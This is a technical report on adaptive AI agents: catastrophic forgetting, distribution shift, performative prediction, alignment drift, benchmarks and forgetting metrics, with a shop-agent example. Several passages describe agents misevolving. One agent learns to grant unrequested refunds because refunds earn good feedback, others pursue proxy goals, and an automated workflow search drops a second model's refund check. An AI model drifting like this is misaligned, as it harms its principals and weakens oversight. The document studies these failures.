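# Catastrophic forgetting, distribution shift, model collapse and alignment drift in AI agents that keep learning after deployment

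## How an agent goes on changing after it is deployed

An adaptive agent is an AI system that acts over many steps and whose behaviour changes because of what happens to it after deployment. Most such agents consist of a large language model and software that lets the model look things up, run programs and act in other systems. For example, an agent that handles orders and refunds for an online shop may answer the same customer differently a year after deployment, because the developer has retrained the model on old conversations or because the agent has saved notes on what it learned from its own work. These changes are usually meant to make the agent better at its job, but they can also make it worse, and the world can change in ways that the agent's learning does not cover.

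This report covers four failures. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent learned from and those it now meets, as when the bookshop it works for starts to sell sofas. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of an earlier ability caused by learning something new. For example, the agent learns to handle sofa returns and begins to get gift cards wrong. Model collapse is a loss of rare cases, diversity or accuracy through repeated training on model outputs. An agent that trained on its own replies for long enough might lose the ability to handle customs disputes that come up only once a month. Alignment drift occurs when an agent's own adaptation moves its conduct away from what its principals intended. Its principals are the people it acts for, in this case the shop's owners.

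### One round of adaptation

A customer reports that a mug arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, reads the shop's refund rules, asks for a photograph and refunds the customer, who rates the conversation five stars. An agent that never changes could do all of this. Adaptation begins when some process uses the record of the conversation and the rating to change part of the agent.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give this loop a compact notation. They describe an agent by four components that can change, θ = (M, mem, T, W): the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. Handling a task leaves a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions from the first message to the last. Then comes feedback r, either from outside (the five stars) or from an internal measure such as the agent's own critique of its work. An update function f turns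 all of this into the next version of the components:

θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

The next customer interacts with θ', and the loop repeats. The designer looks for an f that maximizes total utility over the whole series of tasks, where utility typically means performance on those tasks. If utility counts only the tasks that came in, nothing in the formula protects an ability that no recent customer needed, or a shop rule that customers do not care about.

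The agent can change through each of the four components. In the shop, the model might change through a nightly training run on rated conversations, after which the agent tends to offer store credit before cash. In memory, the agent might save a note that parcels from one courier often arrive damaged. Shao and colleagues give a more harmful example, a service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback and which starts to offer refunds that nobody asked for. The agent might add to its skills and tools by writing a short program that works out partial refunds, keeping it, and running it on later orders. The workflow is the arrangement of steps and of the models that carry them out. It might change when an automatic search for faster arrangements removes a step in which a second model checked every refund above €50 before payment.

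Researchers have built a method for each channel, and Shao and colleagues tested several. In Absolute-Zero, which changes the weights, one model alternates between setting itself coding tasks and solving them, and trains on the results. SE-Agent changes memory by distilling strategies from past attempts and supplying them when a new task arrives. An agent in the style of the Alita framework wraps the tools it has made in a standard interface so it can reuse them. AFlow searches through workflows written as code and keeps those that score well when run.

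All these changes last beyond the task, which distinguishes adaptation from extra effort on a single task. An agent that thinks longer about the cracked mug, or drafts five replies and picks the best, may handle that order better, but it is unchanged when the next customer arrives. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also uses persistence to make this distinction. An agent doesn't have to run continuously to keep changing. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a customer-support agent as "always-on" if it carries a case across many sessions and operators, because what it retained earlier can shape or authorize what it does next.

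### Weights and the ways to train them

A language model consists largely of weights, numbers that control how strongly one unit of the network influences another. There are often billions of them. Together with the text in front of the model, they determine how likely each possible next word is. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next output or action. For the shop agent, the policy might give a 90% chance of a refund and a 10% chance of a replacement when a mug arrives cracked. Training changes the weights, which changes the policy. The agent uses the same weights for many kinds of request, so a change made to handle requests about sofas can also alter how it handles requests about mugs.

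Developers first train a model to predict very large amounts of text. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to reproduce example answers. The shop's developer could collect two thousand good replies by human staff and adjust the weights to make each word of those replies more likely. One or more stages of reinforcement learning (RL) typically follow. In RL, the model produces its own replies, each reply receives a number called a reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

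The choice of reward determines what the model learns. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives an example from Cursor, a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose the model should show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The developer can set the reward to 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. A policy that maximizes this reward will therefore follow the 25% threshold without being given it explicitly.

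Cursor uses the policy gradient theorem to find which way to move the weights. The direction that raises the average reward is the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · R(s, a), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and R(s, a) is the reward. The first factor is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The reward scales that change, and a negative reward reverses it.

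This average is correct only if the actions come from the policy being improved. Data produced by the current version of the model are called on-policy. For the shop agent, last year's transcripts from human staff are off-policy, and so are its own replies from before its latest update. Even one update makes earlier logs slightly off-policy, so a developer who wants on-policy data from real users has to release the new version and observe what it does. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to do this for Tab.

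A low-rank adapter (LoRA) allows training to leave a model's original weights frozen. It learns a small correction that the model adds to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 for it has 65,536 numbers to train, or about 0.4% as many. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the method to a sticky note in a cookbook and adds that it copes badly with large changes of skill. A shop could keep its own adapter for a model that thousands of other firms share, and removing the adapter would restore the original model exactly. While the adapter is in place, though, the agent's answers depend on W + BA, so it may lose abilities even though the original weights are frozen.

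### How far a policy has moved

Developers usually measure how much an update has changed an agent's behaviour with KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. For an old policy P and a new policy Q, it is the sum of P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible actions x. If the old policy chose a refund in 90% of cases and a replacement in 10%, and the new policy chooses each in 50%, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

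KL divergence depends on direction, so measuring from the new policy to the old one gives 0.51 nats for the same pair. Measured from old to new, it becomes infinite if the new policy never does something the old one sometimes did. For a language model, it also depends on the situations used for the comparison, because an update can barely change how the agent handles sofa orders but greatly change how it handles gift cards. KL divergence also doesn't show whether a change is good. The shift from 90% refunds to 50% might be a fault, or it might be a reasonable response to the shop having more mugs in stock.

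A developer wants a deployed agent to keep what it has learned, which the literature calls stability, and to remain able to learn, which it calls plasticity. An agent that could not change would be useless to a shop whose goods and rules change, but one that changed freely would soon lose what it knew. Improving one property often worsens the other. Hou and colleagues formalize the problem as a model learning tasks 1 to k in sequence. At step k, the aim is to fit the newest task while keeping the summed expected error on all tasks so far low. This is difficult because the data for the earlier tasks are by then missing or restricted.

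Even so, an agent must be able to update what it has learned. If the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, the agent needs to replace that one fact without disturbing related ones. The same tension between keeping and updating information exists outside the model's weights. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary written months ago can override new evidence simply because the agent's search finds it more easily.

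### What deployed agents do in late 2026

Most deployed agents that adapt do so through memory, while the developer changes the weights separately and releases them as new versions. In accounts of their main products, developers do not describe a widely used model that rewrites its own weights while it works, though Cursor comes closest to this.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the standard cycle as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and deploying it. Developers can still use conversations with the deployed model to train the next version. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI excludes data from its business products and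 its API, the interface through which firms build on its models, by default, so a shop agent built on the API would not normally help train the next model. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* says the company may train on consumers' chats and coding sessions if they agree.

Cursor runs the cycle much faster, in about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer, its coding agent, on the responses of real users. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and computes new values for all the weights. It then tests the result and releases it if it finds no significant regression. The gains were modest by the company's own figures. In a comparison on live users, edits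 by the retrained Composer 1.5 stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer is learning from deployment in the ordinary sense, but people still build and run the process, and each version stays fixed until the next update.

Smaller firms can now buy something similar. Inc. Russia reports that a start-up called Trajectory connects open models to a customer's product, gathers feedback there and retrains the models automatically. Its named clients include Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, so it is now plausible that a shop's agent has regularly retrained weights.

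Memory has spread much further. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as notes that it saved mainly when a user asked it to. A year later OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and writes memories unprompted, and in 2026 it released a new system built on that process. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a trip to Singapore: once the trip is over, the process rewrites the note about it in the past tense. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory for firms that build agents, stored as files, with a log of every change and the option to return to an earlier version. The announcement credits this memory with a 97% cut in first-pass errors at the retailer Rakuten but doesn't explain how the cut was measured.

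Anthropic also has a process called dreaming, which reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganizes its memory. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, each run uses an existing memory store and up to 100 session transcripts to create a separate store. The original stays unchanged, so a developer can inspect the new store and discard it. The feature was still a research preview in late 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that dreaming finds patterns beyond facts and preferences, including recurring mistakes and workflows that several agents have converged on. In such products, an agent's skills or workflows can therefore change through text in its memory. Automatic searches over whole workflows, like AFlow's, are better documented in research than in developers' accounts of their products.

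The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes sharply between memory and learning in the weights, because a developer can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a single harmful lesson from a network. The difference is real but smaller than it looks. Ding and colleagues note that a deleted record can survive in summaries the agent made from it. An agent with frozen weights and a year of notes may also behave quite differently from the one evaluators tested.

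Models that change their own weights as they work are still mostly confined to laboratories. Google's Titans design, as Transformer describes it, runs a small memory network beside a frozen main model, and the small network updates its weights when it receives surprising input. Researchers at six US universities went further in a November 2026 preprint, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, along with graded answers to practice maths problems, and let it edit the weights directly. Under the second of two protocols, the model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The work has not been peer reviewed, and the newspaper found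 no independent replication. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment did not test whether a model can build one such edit on another.

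## Distribution shift in the agent's tasks and surroundings

An agent can get worse at its job without changing. If the shop switches to a new payment provider or attracts fraudsters, even an agent with frozen weights and an empty memory will make new mistakes. An adaptive agent may be able to adjust, but it still has notes and programs from before the change, and its decisions can affect what customers do next.

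### Which probability changes

Let x be the agent's input, such as a refund request and the customer's order history, and let y be the outcome it has to determine, such as whether the request is fraudulent. P(x) is the probability of each input, P(y) is the overall probability of each outcome, and P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the input. Statisticians classify shifts by which of these changes and what stays fixed.

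In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. When the shop adds sofas, the agent starts getting many requests about them, but a torn cover justifies a refund just as it would have before. The agent's performance drops only if it handles the new requests badly, which is likely if it has seen few examples involving sofas.

In label shift, the share of each class, P(y), changes, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose a fraud check catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 10% of honest requests. If frauds make up 5% of 1,000 requests, the check flags 45 of the 50 frauds and 95 of the 950 honest requests, so 45 of its 140 flags are right, or 32%. If frauds rise to 20%, it flags 180 of the 200 frauds and 80 of the 800 honest requests, so 180 of its 260 flags are right, or 69%.

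The check is the same in both cases and sorts 900 of the 1,000 requests correctly each time, so a developer who watches only accuracy will miss the shift. But the share of frauds among the requests that pass the check has risen from 0.6% to 2.7%.

A developer who knows the new fraud rate can correct for this kind of shift without retraining. At the old rate, the odds that a flagged request was fraudulent were 45:95. The odds of fraud before any check have since risen from 5:95 to 20:80, a factor of 4.75. Multiplying the old odds for a flagged request by 4.75 gives 180:80, the same result as counting the flags again at the new rate.

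Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) because the meaning of the request itself has changed. If the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, a return on day 20 goes from acceptable to unacceptable. The agent's old examples now teach the wrong answer, and more of them would only make it more confident. This shift is also hard to notice, because the requests can look exactly as they did before. Someone has to compare the agent's answers with the new rule. (Label shift also changes P(y|x), since an ambiguous request is more likely to be a fraud when frauds are common, but there the cause is only the new mix.)

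An agent also depends on how its surroundings respond to its actions. If the payment provider renames a field, the same refund command may fail or do something else. *GLOVE* (2026), a proposal for checking an agent's memories against its environment, treats changes in layouts, responses to actions and the meanings of labels as forms of drift. Several kinds of shift often happen together. For example, selling sofas brings new requests, new reasons for refunds and a new courier's booking system.

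### Shift that the agent causes

Some shifts come from the agent's own decisions. If the shop agent refunds cracked mugs without asking for a photograph, people may find out, and the share of false claims will rise. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Developers usually respond to the shift by retraining, but the retrained model influences people too, so retraining may never end.

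A simple case shows both possibilities. Suppose the agent estimates the average claim for a damaged item and shows customers that figure as a guide. Customers adjust their claims towards it, so that the average claim in the next month is €10 plus half the figure. Each month the developer refits the estimate to the latest claims:

next fit = 10 + 0.5 × present fit

Starting from €40, the estimate goes to 30, 25 and 22.5, and settles at 20, because a guide figure of €20 produces an average claim of €20. Each round halves the distance to that point. If customers react more strongly and the factor is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the estimate goes from 40 to 58, 79.6 and about 105.5, and keeps rising. The developer fits the data correctly each month in both cases.

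The general version needs some notation. Let θ be the numbers that training fits, D(θ) the distribution of data that appears once people are dealing with model θ, and ℓ(z; θ) the loss of that model on a data point z. Repeated retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, which means that it is the best fit to the data it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model when

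ε < γ/β

Here ε, the sensitivity, is the greatest distance the data distribution can move per unit of change in θ. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ in every direction, which gives each fit a single minimum. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the guide figure's example, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is the factor in the map. The condition therefore holds when the factor is 0.5 and fails when it is 1.2.

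A stable model can still be a poor one. Suppose the average claim stays at €20 whatever the guide figure is, but the standard deviation of claims is always half the figure. Retraining settles on €20 at once, with an average squared error of 100. A figure of €16 would be off by €4 on average but would reduce the standard deviation to €8, giving an error of 16 + 64 = 80. Retraining never finds it, because each fit uses the latest claims without accounting for how the next figure will change them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the gap between a stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily large. In one of its examples, with ε between γ/2β and γ/β, methods that search for stable points converge on the model with the highest loss.

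The convergence theorem also requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction of the model's weights, which a neural network's loss normally does not do. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this requirement by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. This is reasonable because customers react to what an agent does. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a wider class of problems.

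The smoothness assumption is harder to defend. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that performative prediction assumes people's responses change smoothly with the model and does not model what those people want. Fraudsters may respond abruptly. A gang might ignore the shop while false claims lose money, then send hundreds on the day they become profitable, so a tiny change in the agent's policy could change the data a lot. The theorem's guarantee does not apply in such a case.

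### Whether shift is a failure or exposes one

Nothing inside the fraud check broke when the share of frauds quadrupled, so one can argue that shift only changes the conditions, and that the real failure is a fault the old conditions had concealed. Goal misgeneralization fits this description well. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines it as pursuing a proxy that matched the intended goal in training but diverges from it in deployment. If every upset customer in the training data had a genuine grievance, the shop agent may have learned to refund people who sound upset. It would then have had this fault before any fraudsters exposed it.

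*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) provides experimental evidence of such hidden faults. It measures how often an agent continues with its old task after the experimenters have replaced it. Ordinary reinforcement learning made this more likely in all three test environments, and the agents attended less to the words that stated the task. An agent that ignores its instructions can still score well if the instructions never change. Training that contrasted different tasks made agents less likely to continue with the old one and raised success in unfamiliar situations by 12.7, 4.4 and 4.1 percentage points in the three environments. These results come from one small model, Qwen3-4B.

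The argument works less well for the return window. An agent that accepted returns on day 20 had no hidden fault. It was right until the shop changed its rule, and training on last year's cases could not have revealed the new one. If the agent keeps accepting those returns, the error began with the shift. The shop's owners would reasonably call this a failure, since they chose an adaptive agent to keep up with such changes. It would also be odd to call shift a mere background condition when the agent's own lenient decisions attracted the fraudsters.

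It seems best, then, to treat shift as a condition the agent faces, and its inability to cope with that condition as the failure. In practice, it matters whether anyone could have prevented the error in advance. Broader training and testing can remove a bad proxy or fill a gap in the agent's knowledge about sofas, but a new rule requires the agent to get new information and use it in place of the old.

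### Agents in changing surroundings

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoArena* with chains of tasks in which the goal stays the same and the surroundings change. In the first part, an agent works at a computer's command line. In one chain, it has to publish a web page and serve it on port 8080, while the deployment method, the folder, the permissions or the rules for submitting changes differ from one version to the next. Xu and colleagues made 89 of these command-line chains, most of them five versions long. Each version comes with its own instructions, and nothing changes while the agent is working on it.

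The second part consists of 50 chains of 5 to 15 steps, drawn from the history of real software projects. At each step the agent writes a change to the code, and the experimenters then replace it with the project's actual update so that an early mistake does not affect later steps. In the third part, the agent answers 505 multiple-choice questions about people whose preferences change over hundreds of messages. For example, a person may like hard hikes, give up hiking after an injury and later prefer easy trails.

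Eight language models averaged 43.6% on the command-line tasks, 27.9% on the software tasks and 47.3% on the questions about preferences, where guessing would give 25%. The average of the three is 39.6%, which measures success at tasks, not how well agents maintain their memory. Ding and colleagues therefore overstate the result when their survey of always-on agents cites this benchmark for the claim that agents average well under 40% at keeping their memory in line with a changing world. An agent may fail a command-line task because its memory is out of date or because the task is hard. The main results don't include the same agents in unchanged surroundings, so they don't show how much of the failure comes from change.

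GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the command-line versions but only 31.8% of the chains. This drop largely reflects the stricter scoring of chains, which required it to solve every version, rather than a penalty for change. If its successes had been independent of one another, it would have completed only about 10% of chains of five (0.628⁵ ≈ 0.098). The actual figure is higher because its successes cluster in certain tasks.

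Xu and colleagues identify a specific way an agent's memory can fail, which they call state collapse. Many memory systems keep only the latest version of a fact. Suppose a shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14 for orders placed from 1 March. An agent that has overwritten "30 days" with "14 days" will wrongly refuse a customer who tries to return a February order on day 20. To avoid this, the agent's memory must hold both rules and the order dates each applies to.

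Their remedy, EvoMem, keeps the ordinary memory and adds a history of its changes. Whenever the agent revises a memory, EvoMem stores the old text, the new text, the reason and the evidence. The agent normally consults the latest memory but can also retrieve entries from this history. EvoMem raised average accuracy by 2.4 points on the command-line tasks, 1.7 on preferences and 0.4 on software. The gains on whole chains were larger, at 6.1, 3.2 and 2.1 points respectively. GPT-5.5 improved most on the command-line chains, from 31.8% to 45.5%. On single software tasks, however, two of the eight models did worse with EvoMem, by more than two points each. In a separate breakdown of the preference questions, it helped an agent follow changes over time but not choose between conflicting preferences.

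### Skills and notes that go out of date

An outdated program can do more damage than an outdated note, because the agent runs it. Suppose the shop agent wrote a program for partial refunds when the payment provider took amounts in euros, and the provider then switches to cents. The program still runs without an error, but a customer who should get €12 gets 12 cents.

Ding and colleagues call this skill drift, in which a skill that was correct when the agent saved it silently becomes wrong as the environment changes. A related habit, which they call skill shadowing, is reusing a previously successful procedure after the surroundings or the goal have changed. Past success makes the problem worse because it led the agent to save the procedure and leads it to pick that procedure again. Most skill libraries make reuse easy and do not retest a stored procedure before the agent calls it. One remedy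 in their survey is to record what a skill assumes about its environment and compare those assumptions with current conditions. The refund program, for instance, could check the provider's currency unit before paying anyone.

A note can also become wrong when a fact it depends on changes. If the return window shrinks, a note that customers can return Christmas presents until 24 January becomes wrong, even though it doesn't mention the window. According to Ding and colleagues, memory systems tested on a benchmark by Jung and colleagues carried an update through to the entries that depend on it in only 3% of cases. The survey also reports Kwon's finding that a memory that keeps an outdated conclusion but drops its source is worse than an empty memory, because the agent can't correct the conclusion. Storing the source first fixed the problem in Kwon's tests. The shop agent would do better to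 save "30 days, from the returns page of 3 May" than "customers have 30 days".

Researchers can measure the harm from outdated memories directly. *GLOVE* describes tests in which agents build up memories in one environment, then continue the same task after the experimenters change that environment. Some of the agents use established memory designs, including that of Voyager, which saves working programs as skills, and one has no memory. If the agent without memory does better after the change than an agent with memory, the old memories are doing more harm than good.

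### Sessions without resets

Most tests of agents restore the surroundings after every task, but real work rarely allows this. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) explains why this is hard on phones. Reinstalling the system takes several minutes, so the training environment only returns to the home screen, and files or copied text can remain for the next task. Some effects, such as a post on social media, can't be undone from the phone at all. Similarly, restarting the shop agent does not recover a refund it has paid.

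Without resets, the agent's earlier actions help determine the situations it meets later. A long session therefore shifts the distribution even if no customer or rule has changed. An agent that practised only on tidy order records may do badly with records it has left half-edited.

Froger and colleagues examined this in *No Reset* (2026), which Voss (2026) describes in an Auton AI News article, *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. They turned two existing tests, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which the conversation, memory, files and earlier actions carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as material and errors built up. Reinforcement learning on whole sequences improved them, including on kinds of task they had not trained on. Voss gives no figures for either effect, and the paper was still under review, so the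 article supports the direction of the effects but not their size.

*CRONOS* (2026) reports figures only for robots, which carried out four manipulation tasks in a row without stopping. Some had been trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in separate episodes, each with a clean start, and others by non-episodic training. Both groups did about equally well on the first task. On the second, robots controlled by the model OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after non-episodic training and 26% after episodic training. For another model, SpatialVLA, the figures were 33% and 18%. The gap was wider by the fourth task, and the pattern was similar for task sequences the robots had not practised. Part of the loss in long sessions therefore comes from training on clean starts, and non-episodic training can reduce it.

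Keeping state from earlier tasks can also help an agent. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares agents that keep their state across a series of research tasks with agents that start afresh on each one. All five agents reached good solutions sooner on average when they kept their state. The effect on the final result varied widely by agent and type of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained so much that it nearly caught up with stronger models. Old state seems most useful for saving time on recurring tasks, which would help a shop agent that handles the same sort of return every day.

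To explain such differences, a tester has to separate the effect of what an agent has kept from the effect of what it goes on learning. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) compares three conditions. The reset agent starts each turn afresh, the frozen agent keeps its state but gets no further updates after each turn, and the evolving agent keeps its state and updates it. The frozen score minus the reset score gives the value of kept state, and the evolving score minus the frozen score gives the value of updating. *SWE-Residual* (2026) instead tests the effect of what another agent leaves behind in a project. It starts a coding agent either from a clean project or from the state in which another agent left it, with the same budget, so any difference comes from the starting point.

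### Adapting and resetting

A model that keeps learning in response to shift can still fail. Test-time adaptation updates a model's weights on the inputs it receives in use, usually without correct answers to learn from. *RDumb* (Press et al., 2023) tested this over long periods, using image classifiers and pictures whose distortions changed gradually. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. Resetting an adapting classifier to its original weights at regular intervals worked as well as the best methods or better. Without correct answers, a model can reinforce its mistakes by learning from its own wrong predictions, and regular resets limit how far this can go.

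Agents can also perform badly when they stop adapting. *Forager* (2026) places reinforcement learning agents in a simple world where the task keeps switching between two areas with different mushrooms. Two standard learning methods, DQN and PPO, performed poorly compared with a search procedure. The agents did even worse when the experimenters froze their learning halfway through, and could then collect mushrooms effectively only in the area where they had stopped learning.

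*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent test on language models, with a more useful signal. Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, must follow several complex rules while a second model sends it messages meant to make it break them. The second model changes its approach as Qwen3-8B improves. Before any training, this attacker cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. Qwen3-8B then worked through 100 scenarios in five batches of 20. An automatic checker scored its replies, so the learning did not depend on the model's own judgement.

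Putting earlier examples into the prompt did not help, and the final success rate was 24.1%. Updating a low-rank adapter raised the final rate to 43.9% and 49.0% with two standard reinforcement learning methods, and to 75.2% with a method that also learned from written feedback. These final scores include scenarios the model had trained on. On batches it had not yet seen, the method with written feedback averaged 61.2%, still more than twice the rate without adaptation. Each adaptive method also became less successful on earlier batches, which is a form of forgetting.

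Fallah and colleagues stored each conversation and trained on it repeatedly to get more from it. With one of the standard methods, results improved as they raised the maximum age of a stored conversation from 1 update to 25, but training broke down at 50 because the model had changed too much from the version that produced the conversations. The experiment covers one small model and one adversarial task, and its developers want to offer the system as a service. They also didn't compare it with periodic resets of the adapter, so it's unclear whether the lesson of *RDumb* applies here. Still, their results give good reason to think that a language model can adapt to changing conditions when it has a reliable outside check and fresh data.

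Developers of language agents also use resets, but they often leave the weights unchanged. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents ran by themselves for tens of hours, but after a few hours they became less active and often fell into unproductive loops, even though the software summarized the conversation whenever it grew too long. Restarting the session every hour helped. The agents got a five-minute warning to update their memory files, which survived the restart. This is a practical observation, not a controlled comparison, but the shop could similarly end its agent's conversation each night and keep the agent's notes.

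The benefit of a reset depends on what it removes. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) restarts the environment once in the middle of a long data analysis and compares accuracy on the remaining questions with that of an uninterrupted run. Restarting helped where the uninterrupted run had gone badly and hurt where it had gone well, presumably because it discarded mistakes in the first case and useful work in the second. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because it uses the same uninterrupted scores both to sort the tasks and as the baseline. A task that did badly through bad luck would tend to improve on a second run anyway. A fairer test would judge the agent's state before the restart and score the result on later questions. The shop would also need to judge its agent's state before deciding whether to clear the agent's notes.

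## What catastrophic forgetting is and why it happens

An agent that updates its weights to adapt to new conditions can lose abilities it still needs, as Qwen3-8B did in Fallah and colleagues' experiment. Researchers first drew attention to this problem around 1990, using networks so small that they learned only a few sums or patterns.

### The first experiments

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small neural network to add 1 and then to add 2. The network first practised 17 sums, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. It then trained only on the 17 corresponding sums with 2. According to a review by French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the share of correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training. After five more rounds it was 1%, and after 15 rounds it was zero.

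People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but more slowly. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of this task. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still remembered about half of the first list, while the network retained almost none of it. The network could learn both lists when trained on them together, so it failed because it learned them one after the other, not because it lacked capacity.

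Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in networks trained to reproduce patterns. The networks were trained on the patterns in sequence and quickly forgot well-learned ones as new ones arrived. Further learning could also make them worse at distinguishing patterns they had been trained on from new ones.

The way researchers scored these networks may have made the loss look more sudden than it was. French explains that early studies counted a pattern as forgotten unless the network's outputs came within 0.5 of their targets. A network could therefore drift gradually towards that limit and then fail on many patterns at once. Hetherington and Seidenberg later measured how long a network took to relearn what it had lost. Some networks that had apparently forgotten all the old patterns relearned them very quickly, but later work showed that others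 did not.

The early networks also had no prior training. McRae and Hetherington found that interference disappeared when they first trained a network on random samples from a domain with a regular structure, because new examples then resembled what it had already learned. Language models start with a great deal of such training, so the addition experiment is a poor guide to how much they will forget.

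### Measuring the loss

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, define forgetting through the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Let L_old(w) be a weighted average of the losses on all earlier tasks when the model has weights w. An update from w to w' causes forgetting if

L_old(w') > L_old(w)

Forgetting is catastrophic if the rise in loss is large, though there is no agreed threshold. The loss can rise before the agent makes any more mistakes. If the shop agent's probability of giving the right answer about a gift card falls from 95% to 60%, it will still usually be right, but its loss on that answer, −ln(p), rises from 0.05 to 0.51.

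In practice, developers more often compare test scores. Suppose the shop's developer trains the agent on mugs, then gift cards and then sofas, and after each stage tests it on every task so far:

| After training on | Mugs | Gift cards | Sofas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 90% | – | – |
| Gift cards | 94% | 88% | – |
| Sofas | 80% | 70% | 85% |

Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the agent learned it. Mugs went from 90% to 80% and gift cards from 88% to 70%, so backward transfer is the average of −10 and −18, or −14 points. Average forgetting starts from the best earlier score on each task instead. The best score for mugs was 94%, so the average loss is (14 + 18)/2 = 16 points. If a(j, i) is the score on task i after training on task j, and T is the latest task, the formulas are

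backward transfer = average over i < T of [a(T, i) − a(i, i)]

average forgetting = average over i < T of [max over j < T of a(j, i) − a(T, i)]

Both averages can hide a drop in one task's score. If the final scores had been 100% for mugs and 78% for gift cards, backward transfer would be zero even though the agent had become ten points worse at gift cards. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such measures for mixing improvement on old tasks with loss of old knowledge. Developers should therefore check each task's score as well as the average.

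For agents that act over many steps, *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the policy has moved, for example by KL divergence, and weights each situation by how often the old policy reached it. Suppose the old shop agent often asked customers for photographs and then judged the photographs, while the new one never asks. A comparison based on the new agent's conversations would contain no photographs, so it would miss any change in how the agent judges them. But like KL divergence generally, this measure doesn't show whether a change is for the worse.

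### How a new lesson damages an old one

A training step on sofa data doesn't account for how the model uses the same weights for gift cards. We can use calculus to work out how much damage the step does.

Suppose the agent has finished learning its old tasks, so that its weights w are at a minimum of the old loss. The slope of the old loss there is zero in every direction, and a small change Δ in the weights raises it by about

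½ ΔᵀHΔ

H is the curvature of the old loss, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss climbs as the weights leave the minimum. Now the developer trains on sofas. If g is the gradient of the sofa loss and η is the step size, the weights move by Δ = −ηg. Substituting this gives

rise in old loss ≈ (η²/2) · gᵀHg

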